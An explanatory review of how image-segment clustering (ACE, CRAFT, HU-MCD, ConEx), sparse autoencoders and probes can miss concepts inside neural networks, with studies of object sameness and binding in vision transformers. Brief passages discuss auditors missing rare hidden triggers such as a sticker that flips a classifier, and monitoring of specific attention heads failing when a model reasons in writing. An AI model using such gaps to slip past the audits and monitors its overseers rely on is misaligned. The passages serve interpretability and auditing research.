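# Concepts that image-segment methods, sparse autoencoders and probes fail to find inside neural networks

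## How concept-discovery tools work and how a concept can escape them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it is a search for concepts, which are properties of the input, or of the network's own state, that the network represents and may use. "Contains a wheel" and "the writer is being sarcastic" are possible concepts. A concept can also be a regularity that no human language has a word for, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

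Researchers mostly use three methods to find concepts in a neural network. Image-segment methods cut images into pieces and group the pieces that the network responds to similarly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate networks trained to break the first network's internal states into recurring parts. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect a concept that researchers have named in advance. Each method limits which concepts it can find, which matters most when a search finds nothing. If an auditor looks for a dangerous concept and doesn't find it, the network may lack the concept, or the tool may be unable to detect it.

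### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, or an image into a grid of square patches. At every layer, it has one vector, or list of numbers, for each token or patch. The vector for a given input is called an activation. The vision transformer that Huang and Chang (2025) studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers. Vision transformers of this kind also have an extra token, CLS, which belongs to no patch and from which the model computes its answer.

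Two operations change the activations from layer to layer. A small network processes each position separately, and attention moves information between positions by giving each vector a weighted mixture of material from the others. Both operations add to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so an activation deep in the network is the sum of the original input vector and everything the layers have added since.

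Sums are also the basis of the field's main working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is an activation. Each vᵢ is a direction, a fixed vector of length 1 that represents one concept, and the number aᵢ is the strength of that concept in x. For any one input, most of the aᵢ are zero. There can be many more directions than numbers in x, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, only nearly so. Projecting x onto a direction then approximately recovers the concept's strength, aᵢ ≈ ⟨x, vᵢ⟩. Suppose x = 3v₁ + 2v₂, and the inner product of v₁ and v₂ is 0.1. The projection onto v₁ is 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2, close to the true value of 3. The extra 0.2 is interference, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that a network built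 this way must be robust to it.

Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. There are counterexamples to the strong form, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is so loose that almost no result could refute it, so Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Even where a representation is exactly a sum of concept vectors, the sum has no order. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a representation that only adds a duck vector to a capybara vector is the same whether the duck is on top of the capybara or underneath it.

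### What each tool does and what it takes as given

The best-known segment-based discovery method for images is ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE cuts images of one class into segments called superpixels (small connected patches of similar pixels), runs each segment through the network separately, and clusters segments with similar activations. A cluster of segments that all show tyres then counts as the concept "tyre". Because ACE starts from segments, it covers only concepts "present in the form of groups of pixels", as Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged.

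An SAE starts from the activations instead. Researchers collect activations at one layer and train the SAE to rebuild each of them as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary, which it learns at the same time. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors of offsets; training sets all four. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is its strength on the current input. A latent is one such direction together with its activity across inputs. In the standard design, training minimises

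‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₛ)

where s is the number of latents. The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum that follows it penalises activity, which drives most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Sparse autoencoder designs differ mainly in σ, the function that enforces sparsity. ReLU zeroes negative entries. JumpReLU also zeroes any entry below a threshold learned for that latent. TopK keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty; Barez and colleagues report values of k from 32 to 150. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats the code as non-negative in all of these designs. A latent can therefore add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it, so a concept with two opposite poles on one line, such as praise and blame, takes up two latents.

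An SAE's loss adds up the errors of separate activation vectors and contains no term that links one vector to another. For image models, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling a picture's patch activations, along with their codes, leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered bits of it based on spatial layout, and in practice a latent's map often has holes inside the object. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs to take neighbouring patches into account, which improved recovery of the known concepts in synthetic data in 288 of 300 settings.

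A linear probe is the simplest of the three tools. It is a classifier of the form

ŷ = g(Wx + b)

where ŷ is the predicted label, W and b come from training, and g converts the raw score into a prediction, for instance a probability. The researcher supplies activations with their correct labels, say "past tense" and "present tense", and training adjusts W and b until the predictions match. For a yes-or-no label, W is a single direction and the probe amounts to a projection with a cut-off.

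A probe looks only for the label it is trained on, so a slightly wrong label can make it miss a concept that the network clearly represents. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's reached 99%.

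### Three ways of missing a concept

Someone searching a beach for lost jewellery with a metal detector can miss a piece in three ways. An amber bead is *out of reach* because it contains no metal, so the machine can't detect it at any setting. A thin gold ring gives much the same signal as the ring-pull of a drinks can, so it is *passed over* if the searcher turns on the filter that many detectors have for ignoring ring-pulls. A brooch crusted in sand sets off the machine but is *not recognised*, because the searcher takes it for scrap and throws it back.

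A concept is out of reach for a particular concept-discovery tool if no setting of the tool's parameters could return it as one item. Hindupur and colleagues give a geometric example. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a concept's activations form a cluster surrounded by other clusters, no flat boundary separates it from the rest, so no single latent can represent it. On synthetic two-dimensional data, both kinds of SAE did badly on such a concept, but an encoder that measures distances to learned points did well on it.

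A tool passes over a concept when it could return the concept but its training objective or a later filter does not select it. ACE, for example, discards clusters whose segments come from only a few images. In SAEs a common cause is absorption, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on the token "short". A separate latent for "short" has absorbed part of the general direction, and the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), without further assumptions no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate concepts that always occur together. The latents an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. When researchers retrain an SAE from a different random seed, often fewer than half of its latents reappear.

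A tool can return a concept that goes unrecognised because the usual display does not let a person see what it is. For sparse autoencoders, that display is a set of inputs on which the latent is most active, and a person or a language model guesses what they have in common. If the inputs share nothing the viewer can name, or share something more obvious than the concept, the latent gets a wrong description or none.

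A concept is certain to be missed only if the tool cannot represent it. A different objective or a larger dictionary may recover a concept that the tool could have represented but didn't, and a better display may reveal one that the tool found but nobody recognised. These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) offers some evidence. It examined the part of each activation that SAEs on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models failed to reconstruct. A linear map from the original activation could predict about half of this error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contained linear concepts the smaller SAEs had missed. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant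 as dictionaries grew. It may contain structure that SAEs cannot represent, but nobody has shown what it consists of.

### Distant in the input, local in the activations

A concept can depend on widely separated parts of an input and still be contained in one activation vector, because attention copies information between positions. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images containing one to ten objects. No single patch shows the count, so it is non-local in the input, but it becomes local in the activations. By the middle layers, a linear probe on the CLS token alone recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, and in the final layers, so did a probe on a single patch containing an object.

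Tools that process one vector at a time, such as SAEs and ordinary probes, may therefore find this kind of concept. Segment clustering cannot, because it runs each segment through the network alone, so attention can't copy information from the rest of the image.

Other concepts are non-local in the activations, meaning that they are contained only in several vectors together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a possible case in BERT, an early language model. Researchers could recover the grammatical distance between two words (the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree) by comparing the words' vectors. If that information exists only in the pair, an SAE trained on single vectors will have no latent for it. However far apart the words are in the text, such a tool can find the concept only if some layer has gathered the information into one vector and the tool examines that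 layer.

### Scoring a match

To say whether a latent corresponds to a concept, researchers need a score, and many use F1. It combines precision, the share of the latent's active cases in which the concept is present, with recall, the share of the concept's cases in which the latent is active:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 image patches show part of a wheel, and a latent is active on 80 patches, 60 of which show a wheel. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%, but accuracy is misleading here because a latent that is never active would still score 90%. The F1 of that inactive latent is zero. If the best F1 in a whole dictionary is low, no single latent matches the concept as labelled. The method may have been unable to find the concept, it may have been able to but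 missed it, or the network may not represent the concept at all.

### Decodable against used

A high probe score shows that a concept can be decoded from a network's activations, but the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same model trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to about 60% when the model started with random vectors instead.

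To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene by changing an activation while the network runs. Huang and Chang replaced an object's activation in a run on a one-object image with the same object's activation from a run on a two-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count only weakly there. In the final layers, the swap had no effect, although probes on object patches scored above 90%. In this experiment, which covered one small model and a toy task, how well probes recovered the count did not indicate whether the model used it.

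A direction that detects a concept well can also be a poor guide to what drives the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into SAE latents and switched off selected groups of them. Switching off latents chosen by taking into account how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the latents whose directions were closest to the probe's.

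Another common intervention, amnesic probing, removes a concept from the activation by subtracting its projection onto the probe's direction w:

x̃ = x − (⟨x, w⟩ / ‖w‖²) w

If the network then does worse at its task, it was probably using what the researcher removed, unless the subtraction also damaged other concepts. If its performance doesn't change, the network may never have used the concept, or, as Barez and colleagues caution, it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

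## Clustering image segments: what ACE found in Inception-V3 and what it could not

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. They picked 100 of the classes at random and searched each one separately for the concepts behind the network's answers. Newer methods give better results, but most still work from pieces of images and share some of ACE's limits.

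### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

For each class, ACE takes 50 training images and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This yields about 50 × 145 = 7,250 segments per class. ACE enlarges each segment to Inception-V3's input size, fills the space around it with grey, and records the activation at a late layer called mixed_8. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise, because earlier layers were better at grouping segments by colour and texture and later layers were better at grouping them by object.

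The k-means algorithm then sorts the activations into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres in activation space, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the others as outliers, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain. It then removes clusters that are too small or come from too few images.

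Finally, ACE ranks the remaining clusters with an older method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV trains a linear probe to tell a concept's examples from random images and takes the probe's direction, v. It then checks, for each image x of the class, whether a small step along v would raise the network's score for that class:

TCAV score = (number of class images with ∇h(x) · v > 0) / (number of class images)

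Here ∇h(x) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation for image x. A score of 0.9 means the step would raise the class score for 90% of the images.

As a person would expect, the police logo mattered for recognising police vans and the asphalt under them did not. A more surprising result was that the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48. ACE found the jerseys without anyone having to suggest them, which is the main advantage of this kind of search over a probe.

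About 30 people took part in each of two tests of whether the clusters made sense. In the first, they picked the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time when the other five came from an ACE cluster, and 97% of the time when the other five came from a hand-labelled concept. In the second, they saw four segments from an ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the ACE set as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

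Another test measured whether the network depends on the concepts. On 1,000 new images, Inception-V3 reached about 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the five most important concepts. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The concepts that ACE returned were therefore coherent and important, but none of these tests measured how many concepts ACE had missed.

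### What a cluster of segments cannot express

The cluster that a segment s joins is

k(s) = the j that minimises ‖f(r(s)) − μⱼ‖

where r enlarges the segment and puts it on grey, f gives the resulting activation, and μⱼ is the centre of cluster j. The rest of the image does not appear in this formula. Two segments that look the same after enlargement always join the same cluster, whatever surrounded them in the original photographs.

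As a result, ACE cannot find several kinds of concept. It misses concepts that depend on position, because a blue patch gives the same activation whether it came from the top or the bottom of the picture. It also misses those that depend on size. ACE put two car windows into one concept although one was twice as big as the other, which helps if the aim is to find windows but rules out a concept such as "unusually large window". A cluster cannot represent "next to" or "same colour as", because these depend on a second segment. Nor can it represent the absence of something, because there is no segment to cut out, although a later section describes networks that do encode absences. Slight traces of size and position can survive, since a tiny segment becomes blurry when enlarged and one from the edge of a photograph has a straight side, but they are poor substitutes for the lost information.

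Suppose one photograph shows a cat on a chair and another shows the same cat under the same chair. If the segmentation separates the cat, the chair and the wall, ACE gets the same three segments from both photographs. These produce the same activations and join the same clusters, so no cluster can contain segments from one photograph without the matching segments from the other. More photographs, more clusters or a different layer would not help, because segmentation removes the cat's position relative to the chair before the network processes the segments.

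The argument fails if one segment contains both the cat and the chair. When ACE cuts an image into 15 segments, each covers about 7% of it on average, so one segment may hold both objects if they are small or similar in colour. Inception-V3 then receives the two objects as they were arranged in the image, and a cluster for "cat on chair" could form. So the only relations ACE strictly cannot find are those between things that never share a segment. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged more generally that "more complex and abstract concepts" might be difficult to extract automatically.

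Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022) made the assumption explicit in a similar method, *SegDiscover*, where each element of a concept is "a connected patch of pixels". To restore context after clustering the segments, they trained a second network to predict each pixel's cluster from the whole image. This network can correct the label of a piece of wall that was clustered with sky because the two look alike. Because it learns from the existing clusters, it can change which pixels belong to a concept but cannot add a new concept.

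### Concepts that ACE could return but does not

ACE's frequency filter keeps a cluster if it passes any of three tests. With 50 images per class, the cluster's segments must

- come from more than 25 of the images, or
- come from at least 13 images and number more than 50, or
- number more than 100.

(The second and third tests must count segments before ACE trims each cluster to 40, since otherwise no cluster could pass them.)

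Ghorbani and colleagues gave the example of grass that appears in a single photograph of a police van. Such grass tells a user little about police vans in general, so removing it makes sense. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw, however, needs rare features to be kept. If a small sticker that changes the network's answer appears in five of the 50 images, and each of the three segmentations isolates it once per image, it produces 15 segments and fails all three tests. If the sticker is on only 2% of the class's images, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no images with it.

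K-means can miss common concepts too. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) measured this on ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labelled every region of each image. They ran whole images through DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, and clustered the activations of the image patches. They counted a labelled class as found if a single cluster could pick out its patches with an average precision of at least 0.3. With 16,384 clusters, k-means found 2.6% of the classes, while an SAE with the same number of latents found 26.4%. Because the network processed whole images, isolating segments cannot explain the difference. K-means has to describe each patch with one cluster, while an SAE can use several latents at once.

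The k-means clusters nevertheless looked good. The 16 patches that best matched each cluster had an average purity of 0.795, compared with 0.748 for the SAE's latents. Someone who inspected only these top examples, as in the human tests of ACE, would have slightly preferred k-means, although it found only about a tenth as many classes as the SAE.

### The choice of images

Any such search also depends on which images the researcher uses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), using methods that rely on labelled concepts. They explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled images, ADE20K and Pascal, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. The explanation for "hockey arena" included the grandstand,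 the goal and the ice rink with ADE20K, but a plaything and a road with Pascal.

Concept directions also differed between the two image collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained TCAV directions for 32 concepts on Pascal and again on ADE20K. Most of the directions detected their concept well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The researchers suspected that differences between the collections caused this. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images.

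They recommended using images that resemble the network's training data. ACE does so, since it uses training images of the class it is explaining. But an auditor often has no access to the training data, and ACE cannot return a concept absent from the images it is given.

### When scattered parts are enough

ACE cannot represent how parts are arranged, but it misses little if the network ignores arrangement too. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether Inception-V3 does by making 100 collages for each class, placing examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 classes, including zebra, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

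For classes like zebra, then, this network hardly needed the parts to be in their usual arrangement. For classes where the collages failed, the network may have needed the arrangement, four concepts may have been too few, or the blank background may have interfered with classification. A success shows only that the network can identify the class without the arrangement, and the network may still represent the arrangement and use it for something else.

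The collages fit with a finding in Brendel and Bethge's *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). Their classifier, BagNet, adds up evidence from small patches and ignores where the patches are. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, its top five predictions included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

Image classifiers can still depend on how the parts within a small area are arranged. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut images into a grid and shuffled the squares. A ResNet-50, a common image classifier, kept 83% of its accuracy with a 3 × 3 grid but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. With the 6 × 6 grid, people kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%. ACE's collages keep each segment intact, so they preserve much of the local shape that the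 6 × 6 shuffle destroys.

Some newer networks depend much more on the overall arrangement of an image's parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 16.67% of pairs, and BagNets in at most 5.5%. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, recognised both in 77.78%. If ACE cut these pictures along the edges of the squares, it would get the same segments from the wolf and the elephant, and would miss the arrangement that SigLIP uses to tell them apart. The collage results for Inception-V3 are therefore a poor guide to what segment clustering would miss in a network like SigLIP.

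### What CRAFT and later methods repair

In 2023, Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, addressed two weaknesses of ACE. The grey filling can distort the activations, and each segment can belong to only one cluster. CRAFT replaces segments with random rectangular crops, which need no filling. It stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, such that

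A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one crop. CRAFT can therefore find both "dog" and "grass" in the same crop. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which that concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the mixed concepts may still be separate.

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations from CRAFT and ACE helped people predict a classifier's answers on new images. They divided the accuracy of people who saw explanations by the accuracy of people who saw none, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. For telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15. For classifying leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.05. For telling two species of fox apart, they were 0.87 and 0.78, so people did better without either method.

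CRAFT still runs each crop through the network alone, so it cannot use the crop's position in the photograph or anything outside the crop. A rectangle can include two neighbouring objects more easily than a superpixel can, so CRAFT can detect some relations between objects. Rare concepts are still harder to find, because the factorisation minimises the total error over all crops, and a concept found in few of them contributes little to that total.

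Another approach is to run the network on the whole image and read the activation at each position, which may contain information about the surroundings. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) does this and also lets a concept span several directions instead of one. It could in principle find a relation that the network had already encoded in the activation at one position, but people found its concepts hard to tell apart.

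Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept MCD's several directions per concept but went back to using image segments. Their method, HU-MCD, gets its segments from the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects much more accurately than a superpixel algorithm. It passes each segment's outline through the classifier along with the image and discards activations that depend only on the area outside the segment, instead of filling that area with grey. One of the concepts it found for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because the photographs often show people holding the frogs.

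The most recent evaluation is in *ConEx*, by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026). Like Grobrügge and colleagues, they showed people an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Study | Participants | ACE | MCD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues | 41 | 42.93% | 31.22% | HU-MCD: 70.24% |
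| Elisha and colleagues | 58 | 58.47% | 34.32% | ConEx: 72.13% |

ACE does far worse here than in its own odd-one-out test, probably because people now have to distinguish between concepts of the same class. The table also suggests a trade-off between taking a concept's surroundings into account and making the concept easy to understand. MCD, which lets the surroundings influence a concept, was the hardest to understand. HU-MCD was much easier, which Grobrügge and colleagues credit to its cleaner segments, but it clusters those segments one at a time and so, like ACE, isolates them from their surroundings.

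ConEx avoids part of this trade-off on vision transformers. It runs the whole image and averages the activations of the patches inside an outlined region, so attention can bring in information from the rest of the image. However, it gets its candidate concepts from a language model, GPT-4o, instead of discovering them in the network's activations. GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model tries to outline them. ConEx keeps an attribute only if the segmentation model finds it in at least 15% of the class's images and the outlines cover enough of the object. This makes it closer to a set of automatically labelled probes, and it cannot return a concept that GPT-4o did not propose or the segmentation model cannot outline. *FACE* (2025) keeps CRAFT's type of factorisation but also trains the concepts to reproduce the network's predictions.

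Several of the newer methods can estimate how much they have missed, which ACE does not attempt. HU-MCD, for example, collects everything outside its concepts' directions in a remainder and measures how much that remainder contributes to the answer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved a general result for methods that can rebuild the activations from their concepts:

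completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concepts could achieve in predicting the network's output. The fidelity error is how much the output changes when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. L limits how quickly the output can change as the activations change. A method that rebuilds the activations well has therefore kept most of the information that determines the output.

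All three errors are averages over inputs (the square root of the mean squared error), so a method can miss a rare concept and still have a low error. Suppose a hidden sticker shifts a class score by 10 points but appears in only one image in 10,000. A method that misses the sticker and captures everything else perfectly has a fidelity error of √(10² / 10,000) = 0.1.

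## Same or different: relations between objects in vision transformers

Segment clustering cannot find a relation between two objects, such as a cat being under a chair, if the objects never share a segment. This limit matters only if networks represent such relations. Sameness is a good test case because it depends on both objects. A red square may match the other object in one image but not in the next.

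### Comparing two objects, then two pairs

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on two tasks with small objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the simpler task, each image contains two objects, and the right answer is "same" if they match in both shape and colour. In the harder task, relational match-to-sample, each image contains two pairs of objects. The right answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, so the network has to judge each pair and then compare the judgements.

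Most of the networks were pretrained on large image collections. CLIP was pretrained on images with captions, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on images without labels. After further training on 6,400 images, both scored above 99% on new images in the simpler task and about 98% in the harder one. A network without pretraining scored 80.5% in the simpler task and 50.1% in the harder one, where guessing gives 50%.

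CLIP processed the images in two stages. In the early layers, which Lepori and colleagues call the perceptual stage, an object's patches mostly took information from other patches of the same object. In the relational stage, they then took it from the other object in the pair. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked at layer 6 in the simpler task and layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked later.

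To see what the perceptual stage produces, the researchers searched for one set of directions that encoded an object's colour and another that encoded its shape. They could then replace the colour in the network's representation of an object without changing the shape. When two objects differed only in colour, giving one the colour of the other changed the network's answer from "different" to "same". This worked in the early layers but not from layer 5 onwards, probably because the network had already compared the objects by then.

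The comparison also worked for some colours the network had never seen, so the network had learned more than a list of matching pairs. When the researchers gave both objects the sum of two real colour vectors, the network usually treated them as matching. Averages worked less well, and random vectors did not work at all.

The most direct evidence that CLIP represents sameness comes from the harder task. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the activations of a pair's patches whether the pair matched, and the probe was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards. They then added the probe's "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the network behave as if the pair did not match, while adding the "same" direction had little effect. In later layers, the probe stayed accurate but the intervention stopped working, so the network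 no longer depended on the information in those activations.

Sameness is a direction in activation space at layer 5, although no image segment shows it. An SAE trained on that layer might therefore learn a latent for sameness, but people could easily fail to recognise it because the patches on which it was most active might have nothing visible in common, such as a red triangle, a blue star and a green circle. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports latents in vision transformers that are not tied to one place in the image, and warns that the usual display of top patches may fail for them.

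### Where the comparison breaks down

Lepori and colleagues found the "same" and "different" directions in CLIP and DINOv2 but not in the other pretrained networks. One of these, MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, still scored 93.4% on the harder task. It must have compared the pairs, but the linear probe and intervention did not show how.

Even a network with both stages can fail on unfamiliar images. The researchers took the networks trained on the simpler task and tested them, without further training, on photorealistic pictures of objects on a table. CLIP scored 93.9% and DINOv2 scored 48.0%, although DINOv2's attention still moved from within objects to between them.

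To test whether both stages are necessary, they trained networks from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. Some networks had an extra training objective that rewarded keeping shape and colour in separate parts of the activation. Others had one that rewarded attending first within objects, then between them.

| Task | Extra objective | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on new combinations |
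|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either objective was enough for comparing two objects, but comparing two pairs required both. With staged attention alone, accuracy rose to 66.1% on the training images of pairs but stayed at chance on new images, so the network had only memorised some examples.

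### Relations in general-purpose models

All of these networks were trained specifically to compare objects. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) instead tested general-purpose models that take both images and text. Each model was given two images with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small, and a made-up name for the pattern. The model then chose which of two further images should have the same name. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern.

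GPT-5.4 chose the matching pattern every time, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in 32% of trials. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose to 83%. Among the open Gemma-4 models, the rate was 26% for the smallest and 100% for the largest.

Minegishi and colleagues compared the open models' activations at the last token of each image. Activations were similar for images with the same objects in early layers, and for images with the same pattern in late layers. Attention had thus brought information about several objects into one vector.

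Some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) also pushed the answer towards the matching pattern. Disabling these heads hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, more than disabling random heads did. But when a model reasoned in writing before answering, its choice of the matching pattern did not depend on them. An auditor who monitored only those heads would miss choices made this way.

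### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied a more basic relation, whether two patches belong to the same object. They did not train the transformers any further. Their probe takes the activations of two patches, xᵢ and xⱼ, and computes

score = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

Training sets the square matrix W, which is symmetric so that the order of the patches doesn't matter. The probe then adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. The formula multiplies numbers from one patch's activation by numbers from the other's. Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and one number in each patch's activation is +1 if the patch is on the first dog and −1 if it is on the second. If W makes the formula multiply only these two numbers, the result is +1 for two patches of the same dog, whichever dog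 it is, and −1 for patches of different dogs.

A linear probe for pairs cannot do this, because it adds the contributions of the two patches. If a patch of the first dog contributes f₁ and a patch of the second contributes f₂, the three possible scores, leaving out the constant, are

first dog twice: 2f₁
second dog twice: 2f₂
one of each: f₁ + f₂

The mixed pair's score is halfway between the scores of the two same-dog pairs, so no cut-off can put both same-dog pairs above it and the mixed pair below.

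On photographs from ADE20K, the pairwise probe reached 90.2% accuracy at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, and a cut-off on the distance between the two activations scored 77.2%. The linear probe did clearly worse, as did a probe that assigned each patch to a class, such as "dog", and then compared the classes. The second result suggests that the network also distinguishes between objects of the same class. The pairwise probe's best accuracy was 84.2% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE.

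### Why one patch is not enough

With xᵢ fixed, the pairwise score is the inner product of xⱼ with the vector W xᵢ. This direction depends on the other patch, whereas an SAE latent or an ordinary linear probe has one fixed direction. No function of xⱼ alone, linear or not, can give the right answer for every pair, because xⱼ may belong to the same object as one patch and a different object from another. A tool applied to one patch at a time therefore cannot detect the relation unless attention has already copied information about the other patch into xⱼ.

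Attention can do this copying selectively because it also scores pairs of patches by multiplying their activations through a learned matrix. Li and colleagues found that attention weights in two middle layers of DINOv2-Large correlated weakly with the probe's same-object scores (0.16 and 0.20).

A linear tool may be unable to tell whether two patches match even when the network has copied information about both into a single activation. If the network has not compared them, the tool would have to multiply two parts of the vector, which a projection cannot do.

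Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found a similar difficulty with colours and shapes. They ran DINOv2-Large on images with 18 coloured shapes and tried to recover from its activations which of 64 colour-shape combinations, such as "red square", were present. An image can contain red things and square things without containing a red square.

| Probe | Activations used | Information recovered | Excluding what colours and shapes alone reveal |
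|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CLS token | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic (xᵀWx) | CLS token | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | CLS token | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention with a quadratic readout | All patches | 92.2% | 94.1% |

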